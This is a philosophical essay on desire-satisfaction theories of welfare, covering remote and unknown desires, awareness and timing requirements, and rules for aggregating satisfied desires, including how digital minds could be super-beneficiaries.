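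The dog's case shows that a desire to know can't be the whole explanation. But the dog, like Ann, is delighted when it finds out, and this delight may be why it seems better off.

### Why not settle for belief?

On Heathwood's 2006 theory, a person benefits whenever they intrinsically want something to be true and believe that it is. The benefit equals the strength of the desire, whether or not the belief is correct. Parfit gains nothing from the cure because he doesn't believe it has happened, but a false report of it would benefit him if he believed it.

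Heathwood combines this with an account of pleasure. To be pleased that something is so, he argues, is simply to want it intrinsically and believe that it is so. His desire theory is therefore also a form of hedonism. One objection is that we can get what we want without enjoying it. For example, Heathwood wanted a bowl of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, but hated them when he got them. He replies that he stopped wanting them at the first taste, so he never wanted to be eating them while believing that he was.

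Forrester objects that this theory makes self-deception a good way to improve our lives. If it is easier to convince yourself that your daughter is happy than to help her become happy, the theory implies that you would do better to work on your beliefs. It even implies that it is better for you to believe falsely that she is happy than for her to be happy without your believing it. But Forrester says that when we try to improve our lives, we are mostly trying to change the world.

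Forrester thinks that requiring a *true* belief would not be enough. Most of us have some satisfied desires that we don't realise are satisfied. If true belief were enough, we could benefit by irrationally convincing ourselves that all our desires were satisfied, because some of these beliefs would happen to be true. Forrester denies that we can benefit from self-deception in this way, so he thinks the belief must be connected to the fact in whatever way makes a belief count as knowledge.

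This last step is harder to accept. If a forged letter convinces the novelist that her teacher admires her book, and he really does, Forrester has to say that his admiration does her no good and that she would have been just as well off if he had disliked the book. But she wanted his admiration, she has it, and she enjoys it. Her belief is insecure, since she would have held it even if he had disliked the book, but many good things are insecure. Forrester concedes that he can defend the importance of reliability only by analogy with other values that may depend on what could happen as well as on what does. People who agree with his objection to false beliefs could reasonably require only true belief.

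### Awareness and consciousness

Forrester also prefers awareness to mere belief or knowledge because awareness, as he understands it, requires phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Forrester allows that advanced computers might know things, but he thinks they are not conscious. On his view, they are therefore not aware of anything, and nothing can benefit them even if they have desires. The same applies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave just as we do but have no experiences.

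He presents this implication as an advantage that a knowledge requirement would lack. It is an advantage only if we already think that unconscious beings have no welfare. Someone who thinks this can directly require that a being be conscious to benefit from satisfied desires. That condition would exclude zombies while still allowing an ordinary person to benefit from something they never hear about.

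Lin considers the argument that because only sentient beings seem capable of welfare, welfare can't differ without a difference in experience. He thinks this argument is more promising than older ones for the same conclusion, but that it also fails. One gap is that even if only sentient beings can have welfare, it doesn't follow that everything that benefits them must affect their experience. Lin rejects this experience requirement because he finds no good argument for it and thinks the experience machine gives us a reason to deny it.

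Forrester can agree with Lin about this. On Forrester's theory, two people whose experiences feel the same can differ in welfare, because one may be aware of a success that the other only imagines. Lin's conclusion therefore counts against Preference-Hedonism and Heathwood's theory, but not directly against Forrester's.

Requiring consciousness also creates a problem about attention. Forrester says that we benefit at a given time only if we are aware *at that time* that our desire is satisfied. Suppose a father at work knows that his daughter is safe at school but goes all morning without thinking about her. If awareness has to be conscious, her safety seems to do him no good until he thinks of her. Forrester could avoid this by counting knowledge in the background of the mind as awareness, but he would then need another reason to exclude a computer that has desires and knowledge without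 consciousness.

### The deceived businessman again

The main objection to all of these requirements is that a desire theorist who adopts them can no longer explain why the deceived businessman had the worse life. How serious this is depends on which requirement we adopt. The novelist at the beginning was in a similar position, because she wanted her colleagues' respect and they secretly despised her. If we keep the original strengths of her desires and apply each requirement to frustrations as well as satisfactions, we get these totals:

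| Which satisfactions and frustrations count | Colleagues secretly despise her | Colleagues respect her, and she knows it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 | 10 |
| Those she is aware of | 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 5 |
| Those she believes in | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 0 |

(Her desire about Napoleon drops out of the last two rows because she has no idea what his favourite colour was.)

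Forrester can therefore say that the deceived person is worse off than someone who has real respect and knows it, because the hidden contempt deprives her of a benefit. But he can't say that the contempt is bad in itself for her. He could count unknown frustrations while ignoring unknown satisfactions, but this doesn't fit what he says about Lois Lane. She wants to kiss Superman and wants equally strongly not to kiss Clark Kent. She kisses Superman, and later learns that he is Kent. Forrester thinks she becomes worse off when she *learns* this, although her desire not to kiss Kent was frustrated from the moment of the kiss.

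The loss of a benefit may explain the businessman's case, but it doesn't explain every hidden misfortune. Lukas quotes an example of Feinberg's in which someone libels a man among people whose good opinion he badly wants, and the man never finds out. Suppose he would never have learned what they thought of him. On Forrester's theory, the libel then doesn't make him worse off. Judy's institution collapses a month before her death, so the theory implies that she loses only the benefits of that last month. Most people who think the collapse made her life worse probably think it harmed her more than that.

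Sumner has a different reply. According to *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008), he thinks a person is well off to the extent that they are happy with their life, provided that their happiness is informed and autonomous. The businessman is happy, but he presumably wouldn't be if he knew the truth, so his happiness is a poor guide to his welfare. On this view, nothing can benefit us without affecting our experience, but experience alone doesn't determine how well off we are.

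Sumner leaves it to each person to decide how much being deceived matters, so a man who sincerely didn't care whether his wife's love was genuine could be as well off as one whose wife loved him. Some will find this too permissive. In *Authentic Happiness*, Bognar (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Petersen objects that the businessman's case need not support the information requirement.

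Heathwood thinks that the businessman's life may be high in welfare. He suggests that we judge it unfavourably because it scores badly in other ways, such as dignity or achievement. He offers people who disagree a revised theory on which a satisfaction is worth more if the belief is true. If the satisfaction based on the novelist's false belief that her colleagues respected her was worth 3 instead of 5, their deception would lower her welfare by 2. But Heathwood's original theory loses much of its appeal for anyone drawn to desire theories because they thought the deception greatly affected the businessman's welfare.

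### Does the desire have to last?

Forrester combines his awareness requirement with concurrentism, the view that we benefit only at times when we want something to be the case and it is. Heathwood makes this view attractive by imagining that he has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party but comes to prefer easy listening a week beforehand. If we counted his old desires, we might have to play him music he no longer wants. Forrester adds that eating when you are full doesn't benefit you just because you were hungry earlier.

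Forrester uses two more versions of the oppressed author's story to support both requirements. In one, the author stops caring about his book before his friend publishes it, so the news means nothing to him when he hears it. In the other, he still cares but never hears that the book is out. Forrester thinks the publication does the author no good in either version.

Concurrentism rules out posthumous benefits, assuming that the dead have no desires. Parfit argues that if the exile's ignorance of his children's fate doesn't matter, his death can't matter either, but a concurrentist can reply that death, unlike ignorance, ends his desire. On Heathwood's 2006 theory, it is good for you now to believe that people will carry out your wishes after your death, but whether they do makes no difference to your welfare.

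But a rule about timing doesn't solve the scope problem, because it still counts the desire for a prime number of atoms, which can't lapse before it is satisfied. Heathwood adds that we can easily suppose Parfit's desire for the cure lasted too. So Heathwood relies on belief to exclude such cases, and Forrester relies on awareness.

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, thinks that concurrentism excludes too much. In his example, Helen loved karaoke at university but didn't care how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did sing well, this is good for her now, although she doesn't know it. He contrasts her with Gary, who at twenty-one wants to live in Japan one day, but has lost all interest by the time his company sends him there at thirty. Living in Japan doesn't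 in itself benefit Gary at either age.

Choo explains the difference with two principles: we benefit only at times when we have the relevant desire, and never before everything necessary for the benefit has happened. At fifty, Helen has the desire and the good singing has already taken place. There is no such time for Gary, because he lost his desire before he went to Japan. So satisfying a desire about the past can benefit us, but satisfying a desire about the future can't if we lose the desire before it is satisfied. Choo admits that not everyone shares his intuitions about both cases. He also sets aside Heathwood's and Forrester's theories, because they add a third time to consider, when the person has the belief.

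Someone might say that if Gary will live in Japan, it is already true at twenty-one that he will, so his desire is already satisfied. Lukas says something similar about his own desire that people in the 29th century flourish. Choo replies with the example of Eve, who in 2025 wants to become pregnant in 2026, and does. He argues that if her desire is satisfied early because it is already true that she will become pregnant, we could also say that she has the desire early because it is already true that she will have it. Her desire would then have been satisfied in 1999, years before she formed it.

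Choo's proposal has odd results when applied to Lukas's examples without any other restriction. Lukas gains nothing if people in the 29th century flourish, because by then he will be dead and want nothing. But he does gain if Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, because that was settled before he started to care about it.

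## Can a desire theory do without limits on what desires are about?

Lukas is willing to say that he gains if Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, and that the stranger's cure benefits Parfit. He thinks desire theorists should accept such results, because every restriction he considers either lets in desires that seem just as irrelevant or leaves out desires that ought to count.

Lukas supposes that the Soviet army abducted his great-aunt during the Second World War and that nobody ever heard from her again. He wants it to be true that the soldiers did not torture and murder her. Whatever happened to her happened before he was born, and he may never find out. Yet he thinks this desire is relevant to his welfare, because he cares about hers. He says the same about his hope that his ancestors did not make the family fortune from slave labour. He uses these examples against the rule that a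 desire must last until its object occurs, but the desire about his great-aunt is also a problem for the Success Theory and for Forrester's awareness requirement. If that desire counts, we need some other explanation of why the desire about the stranger seems not to.

### A benefit too small to notice

Lukas's explanation starts from the number of desires he thinks each of us has over a lifetime, perhaps millions or billions. Some are passing, like his desire for a beer, and others stay in the background for years. They cluster around whatever matters most to us, so the tennis player Roger Federer has far more desires about tennis than Lukas does. But both men want, almost all the time, to keep breathing, to be rid of an itch or to have the sun out of their eyes. Lukas pictures a person's desires as a sphere, with desires about oneself in the dense core, those about family, friends and work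 further out, and those about strangers or atoms near the edge.

When we imagine being in Parfit's place, we realise that the stranger's cure would affect almost nothing we want, and we conclude that it would not affect our welfare. Lukas thinks we are entitled to conclude only that the effect would be negligible. It can't be zero, because we would not want the stranger to recover unless we cared about the recovery.

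This explanation relies on an assumption about human psychology, that most people's desires, including their strongest, are nearly all about themselves and what is close to them. Lukas offers only everyday observation as evidence, but the assumption is plausible. It isn't part of his theory, which holds that the value of satisfying a desire depends only on how strong that desire is, not on what else the person wants. Someone who cared mostly about strangers would therefore be made better or worse off mostly by what happened to strangers.

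Lukas might not be troubled by this. In another context, he imagines a man who once wanted to retire to Florida with an intensity of 10 and now wants to live elsewhere with an intensity of 1. If these were his only desires, he would score 10 − 1 = 9 in Florida and 1 − 10 = −9 elsewhere, so the theory would imply that he is better off in Florida. Lukas replies that it is bizarre for a man to have only two desires, and that odd verdicts about such improbable cases don't count against a theory. But people with many strong desires about strangers are not so improbable. Someone who reads the news every morning might strongly want a dozen people to be rescued and never hear of them again.

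We also don't usually mistake a small benefit for none. The desire to be rid of an itch is one mild desire among the billions Lukas says we have, yet nobody doubts that it is slightly good for us when the itch stops. Lukas could reply that we can't overlook this benefit because we feel the itch stop, whereas Parfit doesn't know the stranger was cured. That reply is reasonable, but it explains our reaction mainly by Parfit's ignorance rather than by the number of his other desires.

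### The desire to know

Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, agrees with Lukas that the cure benefits Parfit, but thinks Lukas's explanation doesn't go far enough. Suppose Parfit enjoys meeting strangers, forms a strong desire about each one's life, and never sees any of them again. If all these desires are satisfied, Lukas has to say that Parfit benefits a great deal, which still seems wrong.

Yu doesn't want to solve the problem by requiring people to be aware that their desires are satisfied. Suppose two businessmen want love and respect but have no opinion about whether they have them. One is loved and respected, and the other isn't. Yu thinks the first has the better life, although neither is aware of anything that distinguishes them.

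Yu instead looks for desires that the description of the case leaves out. A realistic person who wanted the stranger to recover would probably also want to *know* whether the stranger had recovered. If you want your mother to be happy, you would probably try to find out whether she is, and worry if you couldn't. The desire to know is frustrated in Parfit's case, and in the cases of Napoleon's favourite colour, the number of atoms and the people of future centuries. If Parfit's desire for the cure has a strength of 5 and his desire to know has a strength of 3, he gains 5 − 3 = 2. In the ordinary case, where we get what we want and know it, the gain would be 5 + 3 = 8. Yu thinks we mistake the modest benefit in Parfit's case for no benefit.

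But Parfit's desire to know is frustrated whether the stranger lives or dies. The table below uses Yu's numbers and adds the case where the stranger dies.

| Parfit's situation | Stranger recovers | Stranger dies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has no desire to know, and never learns | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| He wants to know, but never learns | 5 − 3 = 2 | −5 − 3 = −8 | 10 |
| He wants to know, and learns | 5 + 3 = 8 | −5 + 3 = −2 | 10 |

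Yu's appeal to a hidden desire to know can explain why Parfit doesn't seem to be doing especially well after the stranger is cured. But Parfit's objection was that the cure does not make his life *better*, and the natural comparison is with a life in which the stranger dies. The desire to know lowers his welfare by the same amount in both outcomes, so the cure makes as much difference to him as it would if he had no such desire.

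Taking account of the desires to know also doesn't help enough with the many strangers. If a hundred strangers all recover, Parfit benefits by 500 on Lukas's theory. Including these desires reduces the benefit to 200, which is still a great deal.

The third row of the table raises another difficulty. If Yu is right, the benefit should become obvious once Parfit hears of the cure, because nothing then offsets it. Barrett thinks the satisfied desire does Parfit no good even then. Anyone who agrees needs an explanation other than Yu's for the original case too.

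Another worry is about timing. Parfit's desire to know seems to be frustrated as soon as he forms it, so it may lower his welfare long before the cure raises it, in which case the loss could not disguise the gain. Yu answers with an idea from Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, that many desires are conditional. I might want to see a film tonight only if I still feel like it. If by evening I don't, staying at home doesn't frustrate my desire. In the same way, Parfit wants to know the stranger's fate only if there is a fact about it to be known, and there isn't one until that fate is settled. Lukas would reject this, since he thinks facts about the future already satisfy or frustrate our desires. But on his view Parfit's desire for the cure is also satisfied from the start, so the gain and the loss still coincide.

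### People who don't want to know

Philosophers can stipulate that someone lacks the hidden desire. In that case, Yu accepts what the theory implies, and defends this approach with another example, from Dale Dorsey. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests and become one, or take a pill that replaces her desire with an equally strong desire to remain a pilot. She will get what she wants either way, so a desire theory seems to imply that self-interest gives her no reason to prefer the tests.

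Yu points out that a realistic Faith would have other desires, such as a desire to keep the ambitions that are central to who she is. Suppose this desire has strength 3 and each of her career desires has strength 5. The tests then score 5 + 3 = 8 and the pill scores 5 − 3 = 2. Even if the pill also gave her a desire of strength 3 to lose her old ambition, it would score only 5 − 3 + 3 = 5. If that new desire had strength 6, the pill would also score 8, and Yu accepts that it would then be as good for her as the tests. Yu says the two options would also be equally good if Faith had no other desires of this kind. She would then be like a small child who can either keep wanting chocolate ice cream and get it, or switch to wanting vanilla and get that.

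The corresponding verdict about Parfit is harder to accept than the verdict about the child. Yu says that Parfit benefits *more* if he doesn't care whether he ever learns of the cure than if he wants to know, and more still if he wants not to know, since his ignorance satisfies that desire. To make this plausible, Yu compares a Parfit who wants the stranger to be cured but has no wish to know about it with a Parfit who never forms any desire about the stranger. Yu thinks the first has a slightly better life if the stranger recovers. People who share that intuition can accept Yu's theory, but Yu hasn't given a reason to share it to anyone who began by thinking that the cure does Parfit no good.

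Yu also admits that the strategy is weakest when a remote desire is much stronger than the desire to know, as in Forrester's case of the two duplicates of Parfit. You might spend far more time and money on helping people in future centuries to flourish than on finding out whether they will. The theory then implies that their flourishing benefits you a great deal, and Yu does not claim to have solved this problem.

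### Being attracted and being merely disposed to act

Heathwood also does not restrict what desires are about. In his 2019 paper, he counts desires about other people as well as oneself, and moral desires as well as selfish ones. But he thinks that "desire" has two senses, and that only one of them matters to welfare.

Heathwood distinguishes two kinds of desire with an example from Justin Gosling. A man who has worked all morning longs to go for a walk. A note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company, so he visits the acquaintance instead, with a sinking heart. He must have wanted to make the visit in one sense, because he freely chose it, but in another sense he didn't want to at all. Heathwood calls the first kind of wanting behavioural desire, a disposition to act in ways that one believes will bring something about. Its strength depends on what one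 would choose over what. The second kind is genuine attraction. The walk appeals to the man, and his desire is as strong as that appeal. Heathwood stresses that genuine attraction is a different way of relating to the thing desired, not a behavioural desire with a pleasant feeling added.

On Heathwood's theory, we benefit only by getting what genuinely attracts us. He uses this to explain why giving your friend the last slice of pizza is a sacrifice even though you chose to do it. The theory also fits the thought that originally made desire theories appealing, that nothing can be good for us if we are indifferent to it. One drawback is that attraction is harder to measure than choice, though Heathwood replies that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare true.

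Warren Quinn's radio man example shows why mere dispositions to act seem irrelevant to welfare. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, and argues that this state gives him no reason to turn on radios. Heathwood adds that, if Quinn is right, turning them on doesn't benefit him, because benefits give us reasons. If such behavioural desires counted toward welfare, we could benefit him by giving him more radios to turn on.

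In a similar case, Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he promises you a lifetime's supply. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. If we add up satisfied desires of every kind, the injections make your life much better. Heathwood rejects this conclusion if you merely find yourself compelled to take the drug. But if the drug really appeals to you and has no bad effects, he accepts that you benefit. He compares this to introducing someone to a harmless hobby that they come to love.

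### Two days at the museum

In Fred Feldman's example, a woman takes some children to see a dinosaur skeleton. She overhears other visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and thinks that she wouldn't want that either. She knows that dinosaurs are extinct, so she feels neither fear nor relief. Feldman used the case against a theory of happiness, but Heathwood applies it to welfare. He compares the day Feldman describes with an otherwise identical day on which she never overhears the visitors and never considers being eaten. No dinosaur eats her on either day.

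The second day contains an extra satisfied desire, the desire not to be eaten. If the strength of a desire depends on her choices, this one is very strong, because she would give up almost anything else she wanted that day to avoid being eaten. Suppose everything else in each day is worth 20 and this desire has a strength of 40. The quiet day then scores 20 and the other scores 60, so overhearing a remark has tripled her welfare. Heathwood thinks the days are equally good for her, and his theory can explain why. She would choose not to be eaten, but the prospect is too remote for her to feel any real aversion to it, so the extra desire adds nothing and both days score 20.

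(None of this implies that it wouldn't matter if a dinosaur did eat her. While it was happening she would desperately want it to stop, and she would lose all the satisfactions of her future.)

Heathwood allows that her aversion to being eaten would become real if she thought she might be in danger, and that satisfying it would then benefit her. This has a strange result. Suppose a prankster convinces her that the skeleton will come to life at noon. She is terrified, and nothing happens. Her fear is bad for her, but the theory implies that she also benefits greatly from not being eaten, a benefit she would not have received without the prank. Heathwood can make this less strange by adding a requirement from his earlier work, that she believe her desire is satisfied. She would then gain nothing until she thought she was safe, and the gain would be hard to tell apart from relief.

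Someone might object that Heathwood's theory excludes too much. If a perfectly calm being always tries to win at chess, they might say, something goes well for it when it wins, even though winning doesn't appeal to it and it doesn't mind losing. Heathwood suspects that people who agree are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. He thinks a being that really had none would get nothing out of winning. His view is plausible if the being is as indifferent as he describes, but people who think achievement is good in itself may disagree.

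### What this does for the stranger

The stranger's recovery presumably appealed to Parfit, so Parfit's desire for it passes Heathwood's test. Heathwood says in a note that he has a separate solution to the problem of remote desires, which does not rely on the two senses of "desire". That solution is his 2006 requirement that the person be aware, or at least believe, that the desire is satisfied. The combined view places no limit on what we can benefit from wanting, but it still faces the problem of the deceived businessman.

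Without the added requirement, the genuine-attraction view still helps Lukas and Yu. Yu's hardest case was a strong desire that future people flourish, but the evidence of its strength was how much time and money someone would spend on them, which is evidence of behavioural desire. Suppose a woman leaves half her estate to a fund for people in the twenty-fifth century because she thinks it is right, though the thought of them hardly moves her. Her desire might have a strength of 10 measured by her choices, but only 2 measured by attraction. Lukas's premise also becomes more believable, because most people feel much more about their own affairs than about distant ones, even when they act generously.

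But some people are deeply moved by distant things. Forrester's physicist is passionate about the number of atoms, and Parfit could have been moved to tears by the stranger. Lukas and Yu must accept that such people benefit substantially from events they never hear of. In 2020, Heathwood wrote that the problem still had no generally accepted solution.

### Wanting to be badly off

Unrestricted theories also face a logical problem. Heathwood imagines a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he wants to be badly off, and takes a dull, exhausting job to make sure of it. He seems to be getting what he wants, so a desire theory may seem to imply that he is well off.

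Heathwood answers that the man's boredom and exhaustion involve many frustrated desires, which must outweigh his satisfied desire to be badly off, or he would not be badly off. If that desire has a strength of 10 and everything else in his life comes to −30, his welfare is −30 + 10 = −20, so he is badly off, as he wished, without contradiction.

But suppose everything else comes to only −5. If he is badly off, his desire is satisfied and his welfare is −5 + 10 = 5, so he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his desire is frustrated and his welfare is −5 − 10 = −15, so he is badly off. The theory therefore can't assign him any level of welfare. Heathwood's answer doesn't cover this version. Lukas mentions that Ben Bradley has accused similar theories of paradox, but sets the matter aside.

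A desire theorist could exclude desires about one's own level of welfare. That would be a limit on content, but not one of the limits philosophers have proposed in response to the case of the stranger. The guilty man's desire is about his own life, so the Success Theory counts it. He can't be badly off at a time when he doesn't exist, so the desire also passes Overvold's test. Barrett could exclude it if the man wants to suffer for his victims' sake, but not if he wants to suffer for his own sake, perhaps because he hopes to atone.

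## How could a digital mind gain welfare from things that would happen anyway?

Lukas assumes that nearly all of a person's desires are about that person's own life and surroundings. This might not hold for a digital mind. If someone built one with a great many desires about the rest of the world, and most of those desires were satisfied, the unrestricted theory would imply that it was extremely well off, almost regardless of its own circumstances.

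In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe several ways in which digital minds could have far more welfare than we do. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". This is close to Nozick's "utility monster", who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, but Shulman and Bostrom avoid that name because it is pejorative. Some of these ways don't depend on any particular theory of welfare. For example, fast hardware could pack thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. If welfare consists in satisfied desires, a mind could also gain more welfare by having superhumanly strong desires, or desires that are very easy to satisfy.

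### Fourteen stars and a red button

Shulman and Bostrom give two examples of easily satisfied desires: that at least fourteen stars exist, and that a particular red button be pressed at least once. They think it is more straightforward to build a mind with such desires than one with intense pleasures, because we can attribute desires to a machine without first deciding whether it is conscious. On the functionalist view they have in mind, desires and beliefs are whatever we must posit to explain how an intelligent, goal-directed system behaves. If a machine presses the button when nobody else has, and then leaves it alone, we can explain this by saying it wanted the button to be pressed.

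Shulman and Bostrom also consider other requirements a desire might have to meet to count toward welfare. Some philosophers exclude malevolent desires, or unreasonable ones such as the desire to count blades of grass. Others might require that the mind endorse its desire, perhaps by wanting to have it, or that the desire come with suitable psychology, such as dispositions to feel joy or stress or to focus attention. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet the endorsement and psychology requirements, but that how hard it is to meet a reasonableness requirement depends on how strict the requirement is. They do not examine the view that only self-regarding desires count.

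They argue that such requirements are unlikely to prevent digital minds from gaining welfare with few resources, because people want sensory pleasure, love, knowledge, social connection and achievement, and virtual reality could easily supply close analogues of these. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that easily satisfied desires can be respectable. But a digital mind in a virtual world benefits only as long as someone runs that world, whereas the stars exist anyway. For a digital mind to gain welfare from things that would happen anyway, its designer must give it reasonable desires about the rest of the world. Parfit's desire for the stranger's recovery was of this kind, and a digital mind could want every patient in every hospital to recover.

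### What the experts expected

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked participants to assume that the first digital mind is created by 2040 using machine learning, and to estimate what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years later, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%.

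Sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, or would have a commercial reason to. Some thought welfare might grow more slowly than computing power, or that it makes no sense to say one mind has 1,000 times another's capacity for welfare. Others saw no obvious upper limit on a digital mind's welfare, and pointed out that even a few super-beneficiaries could account for most of the total welfare.

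We can learn little from these forecasts about minds that want fourteen stars. Caviola and Saad defined super-beneficiaries by their capacity for welfare, not by how efficiently they use resources, and their examples were more intense experiences, faster processing and more hardware. They also defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They separately asked how likely it is that a computer system could have welfare without being capable of subjective experience, and the median answer was 10%. But many participants gave no reasons for their answers or said they had hardly thought about the question, so the figure is only weak evidence that unconscious minds can't benefit from satisfied desires.

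### Satisfied from the start

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when the person forms it. His examples include an adult's desire to live past the age of five. He calls a desire trivially *future*-satisfied if it isn't satisfied at first but almost certainly will be, even if nobody intentionally acts to fulfil it. An example is the desire that the sun rise tomorrow.

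The desire for fourteen stars is trivially satisfied. The desire about the red button is trivially satisfied only if someone has already pressed it. Otherwise, someone may need to. The desire that a patient recover may fall outside both definitions, since doctors intentionally bring the recovery about. But they would treat the patient whether or not a digital mind wanted them to, so satisfying its desire takes no extra work. Whether a digital mind can gain welfare without extra work therefore depends on whether the outcome would occur without its desire, even if someone has to work for that outcome.

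Hemmerich defends the claim that we can want what is already true with an example from his school days. A friend told him about Euler's identity, an equation that links several of the most important numbers in mathematics, and he found it so beautiful that he wanted it to be true. He later learned that it had been proved, but he says he still wants it to be true, since he would feel that a weak desire of his had been frustrated if it turned out to be false. Also, if we could want only what is not true, no desire could ever be satisfied.

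Hemmerich then argues that merely forming such a desire can't make us better off. In his example, Gertrude turns 80 and forms an intrinsic desire to live past 70, without feeling glad or grateful that she has done so. He finds it implausible that this desire raises her welfare. Similarly, if you care nothing for arithmetic, it is hard to believe that coming to want 396 + 575 to equal 971 would make you better off. Hemmerich thinks the view that such desires benefit us is harder to accept than the view that counting grass benefits the rare eccentric who wants to do it, because it implies that you could benefit right now from acquiring pointless desires that the facts already satisfy.

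But Choo describes Helen, who at fifty comes to want to have sung well at university. If she did sing well, her desire is trivially satisfied, and Choo thinks this is good for her. Lukas's desire that soldiers did not torture his great-aunt is also trivially satisfied if they didn't. Helen's desire is part of her concern for her singing, and Lukas's is part of his concern for his family, whereas Hemmerich deliberately isolates Gertrude's desire from any larger concern. So his example may show only that isolated desires of this kind do us no good.

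Hemmerich also argues that we can't simply refuse to count trivially satisfied desires. Suppose Dorothy forms a strong desire to live past 50 one second before her fiftieth birthday. It would be odd if this desire could benefit her but the same desire formed a second later, when it would already be satisfied, could not. Excluding trivially future-satisfied desires too has another odd result. Suppose a woman longs to see a friend. In one version, they arrange to have coffee. In the other, they are in the same train carriage without knowing it and will almost certainly meet when they get off. The exclusion implies that meeting her friend satisfies a relevant desire only in the first version.

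### Four rules for adding up

How much a digital mind gains from desires like these depends on the aggregation rule, the rule for combining separate satisfactions and frustrations into a level of welfare. Hemmerich compares four. In his formulas, W is an individual's welfare at a given time, D(x) is the strength with which the individual then wants x, and S(x) is the degree to which that desire is satisfied, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The sign Σ tells us to add up the results for everything the individual wants. (He uses subscripts to mark the individual and the time, which are left out here.)

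- Totalism: W = Σ D(x)S(x). Welfare is the total strength of the satisfied desires.
- Proportionalism: W = Σ D(x)S(x) ÷ Σ |D(x)|. Welfare is the satisfied share of all the individual's desires, weighted by strength.
- Differentialism: W = Σ D(x)S(x) − Σ D(x)(1 − S(x)). Welfare is the total strength of the satisfied desires minus that of the unsatisfied ones.
- Anti-frustrationism: W = −Σ D(x)(1 − S(x)). Unsatisfied desires lower welfare, and satisfied desires add nothing.

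The vertical bars mean that we ignore minus signs. They matter only if we represent an aversion as a desire with negative strength. We can instead treat an aversion to something as a desire that it not happen.

Lukas scores lives by differentialism, which gave the novelist at the beginning a score of 7 − 5 = 2. She scores 7 on totalism, 7 ÷ 12 or about 0.58 on proportionalism, and −5 on anti-frustrationism. On totalism, unlike differentialism, a new frustrated desire does her no harm, which many people find hard to believe. But totalism has defenders. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, Barrett (2021) argues that it can answer critics who say that no desire theory deals plausibly with gaining and losing desires.

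### A million desires about the world

Suppose a digital mind has a million desires about the rest of the world, each of strength 1 and all satisfied. It also has 100 desires about itself, each of strength 10, and only half of these are satisfied. Its satisfied desires have a total strength of 1,000,000 + 500 = 1,000,500, and its frustrated ones 500. By comparison, if a person has 1,000 desires of strength 10 and 60 per cent are satisfied, her satisfied desires have a total strength of 6,000, and her frustrated ones 4,000.

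The last column of the table shows how many satisfied desires about the world, each of strength 1, the mind would need to match her welfare.

| Rule | Digital mind | Person | Desires needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1,000,500 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Proportionalism | about 0.9995 | 0.6 | 250 |
| Differentialism | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Anti-frustrationism | −500 | −4,000 | none |

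The mind gains welfare on every rule, but for different reasons. On totalism and differentialism, each new satisfied desire adds its full strength to the mind's welfare, however many the mind already has. A second million satisfied desires would roughly double that welfare, and neither rule sets a limit.

Under proportionalism, a few hundred such desires are enough to overtake the person, but further ones add almost nothing. A second million would raise the score only from about 0.9995 to 0.99975. No mind can score above 1, and a person with a few modest desires could also reach 1 by satisfying them all. So proportionalism rules out minds with vastly more welfare than any possible human. It still allows super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, because a mind that reached nearly 1 using very few resources would be superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare.

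Under anti-frustrationism, the million desires contribute nothing. The mind scores higher than the person only because its frustrated desires have a total strength of 500, while hers have a total strength of 4,000. If it had 1,000 desires about itself instead of 100, with half still satisfied, it would score −5,000, below her −4,000.

It would be just as easy to make a digital mind badly off. Suppose its million desires are all for things that are false, such as there being *fewer* than fourteen stars. The mind would then score −1,000,000 on differentialism and −1,000,500 on anti-frustrationism. On totalism it would still score 500, as if the million frustrations did not matter.

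The comparison also assumes that a strength of 1 means the same for the mind and the person. If all the mind's desires were a thousandth as strong as assumed, it would score 1,000.5 on totalism and 1,000 on differentialism, and the person would score higher on both. The mind's score on proportionalism would stay the same, because the thousandth appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

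Shulman and Bostrom explain that an individual's choices alone don't tell us how strong its preferences are compared with anyone else's, because multiplying all the numbers that represent those preferences by the same positive amount leaves the choices unchanged. We could stipulate that everyone's preferences get equal weight, but then a thermostat might count as much as a person. If we equalized the weights by giving everyone the same total strength of desire, totalism would rank individuals exactly as proportionalism does.

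### The depressed person and the prisoner

Under anti-frustrationism, a mind gains no welfare from wanting what is already so, which seems to avoid the problem of the million desires. Hemmerich rejects the view for three reasons. The first is that nobody's welfare could ever be above zero. If a life is worth living only when its welfare is above zero, even a wonderful life with one small frustration would not be worth living. Christoph Fehige, who defends anti-frustrationism, accepts this. Peter Singer suggested adding a fixed amount to everyone's score to compensate for a normal level of frustration, but conceded that this seems ad hoc.

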